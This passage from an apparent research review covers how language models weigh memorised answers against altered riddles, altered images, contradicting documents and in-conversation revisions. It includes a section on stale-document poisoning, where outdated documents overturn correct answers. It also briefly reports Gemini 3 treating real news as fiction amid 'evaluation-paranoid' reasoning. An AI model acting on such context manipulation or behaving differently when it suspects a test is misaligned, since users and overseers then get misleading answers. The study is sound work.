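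According to the paper, no model used extended thinking, but Google's documentation contradicts this for two of the nine. Developers cannot turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro defaults to the "high" level, according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*. Fascendini and colleagues kept the default settings for every model except Qwen, so both Gemini models probably reasoned at some length before they answered, while the others had to answer at once and explain afterwards.

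Thinking might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also used thinking and scored only 48.3% on the altered versions, so thinking alone is not enough. A useful next step would be to test Gemini 3.1 Pro at "low", its lowest thinking setting, and the other models with extended thinking on.

### When people miss the changed word

Testing whether people give template answers requires a question whose answer they know by heart, such as the one used in the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark.

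The effect depends on how well the wrong word fits. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* gives the example of Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. Many people don't notice the mistake in a question that calls him a black and white cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. One explanation is that readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a partial match.

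People can therefore overlook a changed fact, much as practised solvers in Luchins's water-jar experiments overlooked the short solution. But in the Moses question, "Moses" contradicts something the reader knows, and the reader has to use that knowledge to reject the question. The reader of the altered cowboy riddle only has to accept "Monday", which contradicts nothing. Answering "two" to the Moses question may also be helpful if the person asking mixed up two names.

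Early tests on language models found the same error. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) used the Moses question and new ones like it, such as where whales have their gills. According to the paper, such errors appeared in earlier models and disappeared in GPT-4. An earlier paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), has a longer list of such questions, including where Martin Luther King started the Protestant Reformation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes "two" as a common answer to the Moses question from early or smaller models. These results cover models up to 2023 and don't settle whether newer models would miss a less famous substitution.

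Researchers have since used the term more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a "semantic illusion" is any wrong answer from a model that can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly. The question no longer has to contain a wrong word, so a result reported under that name may have little to do with the Moses illusion.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

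Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, which lets researchers alter a familiar image instead of a familiar riddle. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, kept the arrowheads but made one line much longer. He similarly altered nine other famous images, for example by replacing the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

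He showed these pictures to eight models in December 2024. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, described most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", they described all or nearly all of them that way. This result is harder to interpret, because the prompt falsely called the pictures illusions and a model could have been following that description.

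The three models also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures. This is a problem for the test, because Ullman included the controls only to check that models could compare two lines or two shades when nothing misled them. Ullman collected no human answers, but it is reasonable to assume that people would correctly compare two lines of obviously different length.

The newest follow-up, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), tested two models from autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In October 2026, Watanabe showed them 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions, with extended thinking on and off. When a drawing had a real difference of 10% in length, size or shade, Sonnet chose the correct side at least 99% of the time in both modes. Haiku did so every time with thinking and 77% of the time without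 it.

These drawings had no arrowheads or other misleading parts, so they were easier than Ullman's. Other control drawings were more like his test, because they kept the overall look of an illusion but not its cause. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out of them seem to mark the corners of a white triangle. Watanabe turned the cuts outward, which should have made the triangle disappear, but the models still reported one in at least 90% of their answers. Three other figures gave similar results. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned the illusion and its typical answer before the models gave that answer.

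Recognizing a famous figure doesn't explain all the results, though. For several real illusions, including Müller-Lyer, Sonnet reversed its answer when Watanabe reversed the arrowheads or other misleading parts, which a model reciting one fixed answer wouldn't do. Watanabe tested models from only one company and, like Ullman, didn't test people.

### An extra leg and a fourth stripe

Counting questions have clearer right answers than questions about illusions do. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs, a puma with five, or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

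All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures and 2.12% on the animals with an extra leg. In 75.70% of cases the models gave the usual answer, such as four legs for the puma. This *bias rate* corresponds to the template rate for word problems. Accuracy fell much more than on RoR-Bench's image pairs, where the average drop was about 35 points.

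In a further experiment, Vo and colleagues separated familiarity from difficulty in counting by removing or replacing the background. Accuracy rose to 38.14% and the bias rate fell to 35.12%, so the familiar surroundings had encouraged the usual answer. But the share of other wrong answers also rose, from about 7% to 27%, because many of the models that stopped giving the usual count still couldn't give the right one.

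One set of pictures had no familiar subject, only grids in which the number of dots or marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models answered questions about that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 56% of their errors followed the pattern in the surrounding cells. The researchers had invented the grids, so memorisation can't explain these errors, but shortcut learning or weak use of the context could.

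People weren't perfect on these pictures either. Under a time limit, their scores ranged from about 45% to about 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 554 pairs of pictures and 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers mostly kept the counts small, so that counting would be easy, and switched extended thinking off. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors the models gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Turning extended thinking on in four of the open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points.

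These scores are much higher than those of the 2025 models, but the pictures are different and may be easier, so we can't tell from the two studies how much models have improved. Having four options to choose from explains little of the difference, because the models still averaged 46.8% without them.

Twenty-five people answered each question after seeing the picture for a few seconds, and their most common answer counted. Scored this way, people got 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. If each person were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of the 25 would be right about 98% of the time. The scores show that the altered pictures are clear enough for a group to agree on, but not that individuals almost never make mistakes.

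Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, possibly because a missing part leaves nothing in the picture to see. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, and 22% to 36% of the time when there were extra parts, such as a second tail.

Both counting studies also examined the models' internal workings. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the part of the model that processes the image, and it recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models giving the usual count had put less weight on the parts they were asked to count, and that increasing this weight reduced the error. Weak contextual integration predicts this result, but nobody has yet shown the same for an altered riddle.

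## Experiments in which the text contradicts what the model learned

A picture of a five-legged puma contradicts what a model has learned about pumas, and a knowledge-conflict experiment creates the same kind of contradiction in text. Researchers ask a model factual questions with no other text in the context and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask each of these questions again, this time with a short document in the context that gives a different answer. Finally, they count how often the model gives its original answer, the document's answer, or some other answer.

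Without the first step, there may be no conflict to study. If a model never learned the population of a small Iranian village, a document that misstates the figure doesn't contradict anything the model learned.

Early results were mixed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced facts in passages with similar but incorrect ones and found that models strongly tended to give the answers from their training data. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that models could follow the context closely or repeat their stored answers, depending on how the context presented the new claim. Whether models follow the context matters in practice because many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the context before answering.

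### Strong priors and implausible values

A model can get full marks on a test that contains only false documents by ignoring every document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore also counted cases in which the document was right and the model was wrong without it. Their nearly 1,300 questions cover drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. To make false documents, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or absurdly. For example, they changed Miami to Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole, or "Miameme".

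The table gives the results in percent. None of these models, all available by mid-2024, had extended thinking.

| Model | Followed the document when only the stored answer was right | Followed the document when only the document was right | Kept the stored answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
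| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

(The paper's prose gives half of some of these rates, such as 15.7% instead of 31.3% for Claude 3 Opus, apparently because it divides by both kinds of question together.)

These models rarely kept a wrong stored answer when the text contradicted it, and were far more likely to abandon a right one. The last column probably understates how strongly a model can favor a stored answer over the text, because models tend to be less confident in answers they get wrong. They have a much stronger expectation of the answer to a famous riddle.

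Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer without the document. For each 10-point rise in this probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Models also followed documents less often when the value in the document was further from their own.

Bayes' rule predicts both effects. The prior odds favor the stored answer more heavily when the model is confident in it or when the new value is as unlikely as "Miameme", so the document has to provide stronger evidence to change the answer.

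The results also suggest getting one answer with the document and one without, then keeping the one with the higher average token probability. This simple correction raised accuracy in all three models that Wu and colleagues tried it on, but it also made the models keep more wrong stored answers.

### Persuasive contexts and susceptible entities

When a model adopts a document's answer, ClashEval's counts don't show whether the document was convincing or the model's own answer was easy to change. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for each. The *persuasion score* of a context shows how much the model's answer depends on that context. The *susceptibility score* of an entity, such as a person or a place, shows how much contexts in general can change the model's answers about it.

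Both measures use mutual information, a standard quantity for how much one thing reveals about another. For a fixed question about an entity, its usual form gives:

persuasion of context *c* = sum over all answers *a* of P(*a* given *c*) × log₂[P(*a* given *c*) ÷ P(*a*)]

susceptibility of the entity = average persuasion over all contexts

Here P(*a*) is the answer's probability averaged over all the contexts. The scores are in bits, and a score of zero means the context makes no difference.

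Suppose that there are four equally likely documents about a city. One places the city in a new country, and the other three don't mention its location. The model always gives the stored answer after those three. For a famous city, it accepts the new country 40% of the time, and for an obscure one, always. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Famous city | Obscure city |
|---|---|---|
| New country, after the document that names it | 40% | 100% |
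| New country, averaged over the four documents | 10% | 25% |
| Persuasion of the document with the new country | 0.45 bits | 2 bits |
| Persuasion of each other document | 0.15 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Susceptibility | 0.23 bits | 0.81 bits |

The same document is much less persuasive about the famous city, where the 0.45 bits come from 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.9), and the susceptibility is (0.45 + 3 × 0.15) ÷ 4.

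Du and colleagues expected models to rely more on stored knowledge about entities that appear often in training text, and they found a relationship between the scores and how familiar the entities were. Similarly, Fascendini and colleagues found that a model was less likely to solve an altered riddle when it knew the original well. But Du and colleagues' scores measure only how far the answers moved, so a document that merely confused the model would also score as persuasive.

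### Facts that changed after training

In most of these experiments, researchers invent the new value. But some facts do change after a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end. For example, the baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets in 2025. A model with an earlier cutoff should accept a document that reports the move, because players often change teams, but reject one that changes his birthplace from Santo Domingo to Havana, because birthplaces don't change.

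Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether models make this distinction. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and about as many stable ones. Another model wrote each document as a paragraph of three or four sentences. The researchers prompted the tested models to evaluate the document critically and decide whether to rely on it or on memory. The table gives percentages for six models, all using extended thinking.

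| Model | Changed fact, true document: right answer | Changed fact, true document: same answer as without it | Stable fact, false document: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2 | 8.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 9.6 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5 | 5.3 | 91.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0 | 6.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 19.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 10.1 | 58.6 |

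OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models resisted false documents best but also accepted the fewest true updates. Outdated answers explain only part of their low scores on changed facts. The 19.1% for GPT-OSS-120B includes some correct answers, since the model answered 11.5% of these questions correctly without a document. At least 31% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers did not match the true answer, the invented alternative or the model's own unaided answer.

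The models knew only about a third to a little over half of the birthplaces and other stable facts, so the false versions in the documents didn't always contradict what a model knew. But knowing the right answer made little difference to whether a model accepted the document.

Wallat and colleagues then used a language model to check the written reasoning for three steps: noticing a conflict, recognising whether the fact can change, and using that to settle the conflict. GPT-OSS-120B noticed a conflict in 42% of 1,000 cases where the fact was stable and the document was false. It had learned the answer in only half of these cases, so it may have noticed most of the real contradictions. It judged whether the fact could change in 79% of the 1,000 cases, but used that judgement to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. When the fact had changed and the document was true, it did so in 63% of cases.

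GPT-OSS-20B's score on changed facts rose from 51.5% to 63.8% when the prompt also gave the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff. An instruction to consider whether the answer changes over time raised the score to 71.6%. Neither addition helped the model reject false documents about stable facts. The models seem to have learned that recent news can replace an old fact, but not that a claim that someone's birthplace has changed is suspicious.

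### Disputes about today's date

The current date is another fact that changes after training. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model's training data reached only to 2024, and at first it had no internet access. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it rejected 2025 as the current year and replied that Karpathy was tricking it. It accepted the date once it could look things up.

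A model should be able to avoid this mistake without looking anything up. People use a model for months or years after its training ends, so the best guess for the current date is some time after the cutoff. The training data suggest an earlier date because nearly every document in them was written before the cutoff. This stale prior affects every model as soon as it comes into use.

A model can also follow a text without accepting that it is true. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, quotes summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning as it edited a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The model treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025 and continued editing it.

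In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *WIRED* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn’t happen," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot didn't. ChatGPT had no grounds for a flat denial, because its training data didn't cover events after its cutoff, though some doubt was reasonable, since it had only the user's word for a startling claim.

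Whether a model gets the date right can depend on the software around it. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's web app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, a tool for developers. A reply explains that the app lets the model look up the date. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user's report from 2026, describes Gemini making the same kind of mistake in a coding tool. These reports have the same limits as the riddle screenshots.

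### When the new fact is only one step in the reasoning

In ClashEval, a model that accepts the document can copy the answer from it. A harder test gives the model a new fact and asks about something that follows from it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give this example: if Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris.

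They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, the second with extended thinking, on yes-or-no questions about causes. Guessing would be right half the time. The prompt contained one of four kinds of premise:

- **A familiar cause.** Told that heavy rain causes flooding, the model had to decide whether rain damages infrastructure. Accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
- **A new cause.** Told that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, the model had to decide whether rain improves his health. Accuracy was between 60% and 75%.
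- **A contradictory cause.** Told that heavy rain makes deserts expand, the model had to decide whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. Accuracy fell close to 50%.
- **An irrelevant cause.** Told that fatty food causes heart attacks, the model had to decide whether rain leads to flooding. Accuracy was high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5.

The models could therefore ignore a premise that had nothing to do with the question, but couldn't reliably reason from one that contradicted what they had learned. Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's score to about 90% on new causes but helped only slightly with contradictory ones. Some questions are debatable, though, so a low score can reflect disagreement with the answer key as well as a failure to use the premise. A person who accepts that rain makes deserts expand may still doubt that it is good for cacti.

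Yamin and colleagues suggest that companies may make the problem worse when they train models to stay close to known facts, although the same training should help a model reject false documents.

Real questions often depend on several updated facts. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,500 problems into the facts that each requires. One question asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister starts with the wrong person. Feng and colleagues asked each model about every fact ten times, then gave it the facts for which its most common answer was wrong.

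On 500 questions built from Wikidata, most models did much better with up-to-date facts. Qwen3-8B without extended thinking rose from 26.8% to 91.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 49.8% to 93.7%, but Llama 3.2 11B rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%. Updated facts can make performance worse, as the paper's abstract warns, but only for some models and methods. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 94.0% to 98.7%, while its score on programming tasks hardly changed.

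A model can also reach a correct final answer using an outdated fact. It might use the wrong president's spouse, for example, and still name the right birthplace because both spouses were born there. Feng and colleagues therefore checked whether the written reasoning contained every required fact. Llama 3.2 11B gave both a correct answer and complete reasoning on only 13.1% of the Wikidata questions. But a model can also use a fact without writing it down. With extended thinking and the missing facts, the small Qwen3-1.7B solved 75.6% of the mathematics problems, up from 58.6% without either, yet only 7.1% of its responses had both a correct answer and complete reasoning. Some of these low scores may therefore reflect which facts the model wrote down more than which facts it used.

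Finding the relevant fact can be harder than accepting it. When Feng and colleagues mixed in the missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen3-8B fell from 73.6% to 11.2% on this stricter measure, while OpenAI's o4-mini fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Both models used extended thinking. Neither Qwen's stored knowledge nor the questions had changed, so weak use of the context explains its drop better than a strong prior does.

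Some of the missing facts in this test were not knowledge conflicts, because a model that gives ten different wrong answers to a question has no firm stored answer for the new fact to contradict.

### When the document is out of date

A model that always trusted the context would pass most of these tests, but it would also repeat outdated information from any document it was given. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules in which official guidance had been replaced. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn a forty-year-old doctrine about how far courts should defer to federal agencies. They gave models a real but outdated document for each case and counted how many answers that had been correct without the document became wrong.

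With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 37% of the correct answers from a Qwen2.5 model and 30% of those from a Llama 3.1 model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. The models were then also doing what the prompt asked, so the rates without the instruction are better evidence of misplaced trust. The models followed matching up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

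Being accurate unaided gave little protection. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

A date on a document may not be enough to stop a model from using outdated guidance. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 cases by keeping the old document and the question the same and changing only the supposed date of the question, from one when the guidance was right to one when it was outdated. The models changed their answers only a little. But when the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave this information, and in all 50 when a small table did.

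These large models could apply the rule but rarely worked it out from the dates. The dates alone don't show when the guidance changed, so a model has to rely on its stored knowledge for that. A system that looks up documents can provide this information instead if it records when each document stopped applying. Ranking newer documents higher helped less, reducing the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

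A model can reject more false documents without rejecting more true ones. In ClashEval, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each followed about 90% of the documents that corrected them, but Opus followed only half as many false documents as GPT-4o did.

### Stored facts and context inside the model

In 2024, Ortu and colleagues described such conflicts as a "competition of mechanisms". They gave models a false statement about a familiar subject, followed by the same statement with its ending left for the model to complete. One process in the model recalls the stored fact, while another copies the word from the prompt. Each raises the score of its own candidate for the next word. The researchers followed these scores through the layers of the network and found places where changing the model's *attention*, which carries information from one part of the text to another, changed the relative scores of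 the two candidates. They used GPT-2 and Pythia, which are old and small by current standards.

Ahmed and colleagues studied larger models by swapping parts of their internal state. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question and copied the numbers the model had computed at that date's position from one prompt into the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, this moved the preference between the two answers by 7.82 *logits*, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A shift of that size multiplies the odds by about 2,500. The same swap at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by only 0.03. The information about the date clearly influenced the answer, but the researchers had selected cases, up to 20 per model, in which the model already reacted to the date correctly. The experiment therefore shows how the process works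 when it succeeds.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured a different prior in September 2026. When a model has little to go on, it tends to predict words that are common in its training text. They found that a single direction in the model's output layer represents these word frequencies. This lets them write a prediction as:

P(next word given context) is proportional to (word frequency)^λ × evidence from the context

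The exponent λ sets the weight of the word-frequency prior. If one word is 100 times as common as another, but the context favours the rarer word by 20 to 1, then with λ = 1 the common word wins by 5 to 1. With λ = 0.5, its frequency advantage shrinks from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, so the rarer word wins by 2 to 1.

In coherent Wikipedia passages, λ, the weight of the prior, started high and fell as the text accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and jumped back up when they spliced in a different article. The weight therefore depends on how much information the context provides rather than on its length. λ was generally lower in larger models, and significantly lower in 12 of 13 models with further training in reasoning or mathematics than in the versions without it.

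Liu and colleagues also reduced λ directly, which removed about a seventh of Llama 3.2 3B's errors on the GSM8K school mathematics questions. In one question, a child shares cookies with four friends, and the model had left the child out of the count. With a lower λ, a less common word became the most likely continuation, and the model then counted all five. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant for only two.

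This prior concerns common words, not stored facts or famous solutions. A model reciting the surgeon riddle might have a low λ, because the familiar opening strongly predicts the words that follow. Recitation from memory would then count as good use of the context. The fall in λ therefore doesn't show that a longer prompt protects against template answers.

### From one fact to a whole method

GPT-4o followed 90% of the documents that corrected it in ClashEval, but solved only 21% of the altered problems in RoR-Bench. One especially important difference between the tests, among many, is that ClashEval's documents contain the answer, so a model can copy it. The altered boat problem states that the boat drifts, but the model still has to work out that it moves at the speed of the current. Yamin and colleagues' questions are closer to the boat problem, and even GPT-5 with extended thinking did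 little better than chance on them when the premise contradicted what it had learned.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the question stressing that the surgeon is male also contains its answer. To answer that question correctly, the model has to recognise that there is nothing to solve. A document about Juan Soto replaces one team with another but doesn't change the method of answering.

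A recalled method also has more opportunities to influence the answer than a stored fact that competes with a document over a single name, because the method can build up support as the model writes. Once a model has written "this is the Monty Hall problem", that sentence becomes part of the context and makes the next step of the familiar solution more likely. This would fit Jang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning behind wrong answers moved closer to the classic solution as it went on.

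Researchers could test this directly with methods from knowledge-conflict research. They could measure the probability a model gives to the classic answer, as ClashEval does for facts, and check whether a higher probability leads to more template answers. In open models, they could also swap the internal state at "drifts" with the state at "sails". If the swap changed the answer when the model solved both versions, but not when it gave the template answer, then the changed word would not be influencing the choice of method in the template cases.

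## Experiments in which a fact is revised within the conversation

If a model gives the old day for a rescheduled meeting, memorisation can't be the cause, because both days appear only in the conversation. The error could still come from a shortcut learned in training, such as answering with the last day mentioned, which gives the wrong day if someone brings up the old one again.

### Old values and long prompts

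The most detailed study of these errors is *When Context Changes*, from September 2026. In its simplest test, Qwen2.5-7B read 20, 40 or 80 lines that assigned values to named variables, then had to give the latest value of one of them. That variable had two, four or eight earlier values, or none in control prompts of the same length.

The model made almost no mistakes on the controls. With two old values, it was right on 91% of the 20-line prompts and 70% of the 80-line ones. With eight, those figures fell to 51% and 38%. Longer prompts therefore made the task harder only when they contained old values that the model could confuse with the current one.

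In 331 of its 333 wrong answers, the model gave an old value of the right variable, usually a recent one. When there were four old values, it gave the latest of them in 81% of these errors, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

Other studies differ on which outdated value models return. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models wrongly gave the most recent outdated values when there were few updates, and much earlier ones as updates accumulated. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that models tended to return the earliest values. In all 39 models it tested, early information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse. The studies used different tasks, so which value a model returns probably doesn't depend on the order of the values alone.

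Larger models handled more revisions. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o got 7 of 50 prompts wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got 11 wrong, always by giving an old value. In a separate test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it wrote a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with extended thinking, answered all 36 correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly and gave old values on the other two. Newer models with extended thinking seem to handle plain revisions well, but the study doesn't report results for them with it turned off.

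Multiple-choice questions can hide how often a model's errors come from answering with the old value. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70% whether it wrote its own answers or chose from a list. But old preferences made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its own answers and 29% when it chose from a list.

### When the old value comes up again

Most of the study's other experiments use 1,200 artificial dialogues in which a user states and revises preferences for music, meals and ways of learning. In half of the dialogues, the user later mentions an old preference. For example, a user who has replaced "visual" with another learning style says something like "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options". Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 12% of the dialogues with such a remark, compared with 66% of those without one.

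The remark is ambiguous because a person who is still thinking about an option may be going back to it. The researchers therefore replaced it with a statement that the old value was an earlier choice and no longer current. On the same dialogues, Qwen's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 99%, so much of the original failure was due to the ambiguous wording.

A further test changed only the position of the clear statement. Qwen gave the old value 15% of the time when the statement came long before the question and 37% of the time when it came shortly before. The meaning was the same in both positions, so the difference looks like the result of a shortcut based on which value came up most recently. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. The shortcut can't explain the errors in the lists of variables, where the current value was the last one assigned.

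### Logs with thousands of changes

The study's hardest test for new models uses logs from an imaginary warehouse or software release system. Sixteen slots each hold one item, and 2,048 operations move the items around. For example, an operation that lists slots 9, 14 and 12 moves the item in slot 9 to slot 14, the one in slot 14 to slot 12, and the one in slot 12 to slot 9. Cancelled and trial operations have no effect. The model must say which item ends up in a particular slot.

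With extended thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's responses reached the 128,000-token limit without an answer, so it was right in 18 of the 31 it finished. When the prompt instead listed the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

The researchers treat these as further cases of using outdated information, but unlike in the meeting example, the current contents of a slot never appear in the log, so the model has to work them out. In all 31 finished responses, Opus traced the item backwards from the end of the log. In one published failure, it followed 210 moves correctly and then misread the next one. That trace had covered about three quarters of the log, which suggests about 280 moves for the whole log. At that length, about one error in every 500 moves would be enough to lower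 Opus's success rate to 58%.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but almost any wrong answer would have done so. If a slot changes contents about 280 times and there are only 16 items, almost every item will have been there at some point. The result shows that these models can't reliably do a very long calculation without writing out the steps, but not that they are biased toward outdated facts.

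The study's decision tasks, such as booking a venue or scheduling a session after the requirements have changed several times, are closer to ordinary use. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, all with extended thinking, each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts that included the full history. The remaining responses were cut off, failed or didn't follow the required format, and none was a readable decision based on an old requirement.

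### Looking for the current value inside the model

A model that gives an old value may have lost the current one, or it may still have the current value but select the old one. The researchers used several methods to tell which happens, all on open models that are small by current standards. The table shows which models each finding comes from.

| Finding | Models |
|---|---|
| A probe can recover the current value when the answer is an old one | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-160M |
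| A revision shifts attention towards old values, even when the answer is correct | Five models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Attention to old values is higher in failures than in correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B; no clear difference in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Replacing parts of a failed run moves the answer towards the current value | Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-160M |
| Redirecting attention corrects answers | Seven Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |

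The researchers trained a probe to identify which of 21 possible values was current from the model's internal state just before it answered. When the model gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Probes trained on randomly reassigned labels assigned it only 3% to 6%. After an adjustment for prompt length, the real probe's scores were about 7 points lower on failures than on correct answers, so some of the information had weakened. Like other probe results, this shows that the information was present but not that the model used it.

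**Attention.** At each position in the text, a model computes how well that position matches every earlier one and turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. It then gathers information from the earlier positions in proportion to their weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called *attention heads*. The researchers measured how much of the attention to the queried variable's values went to old ones:

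old-value share = attention to old values ÷ (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Llama made the same kind of error, so a general shift of attention at the final position can't fully explain it.

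**Replacing components.** A difference in attention could also be a side effect of the error. To test for a cause, the researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and made a matching version of each that it solved. In the matching version, the old values stayed where they were but belonged to other variables. The researchers then copied one part of the model's computation from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the answer moved:

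recovery = (gap after copying − gap in failed run) ÷ (gap in successful run − gap in failed run)

The gap is the score of the current value minus the score of the old one. Suppose the gap is −2 in the failed run and 4 in the successful run, a difference of 6. If copying one component from the successful run into the failed run raises the gap from −2 to 1, the recovery is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

Copying the internal state from late layers recovered 78% of the gap on average, while copying it from early or middle layers recovered nothing. Another test copied only the *keys*, the numbers that determine how strongly a position attracts attention. Copying keys for the old values recovered 49%, but copying the key for the current value made the answer worse. This points to competition from the old values rather than a poor record of the current one. However, the method itself partly produces this result,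 because the copied keys came from lines about other variables and so should match the question less well.

The researchers could test individual heads more thoroughly in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of its old-value errors, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 9%.

In Pythia, a repair could also lose its effect later in the conversation. Replacing the key of the update with one from a successful run corrected 93% of the errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came first. In most of the failures, the model favoured the current value just after the update and switched to the old one as it read the rest of the conversation.

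### How several old values can outweigh the current one

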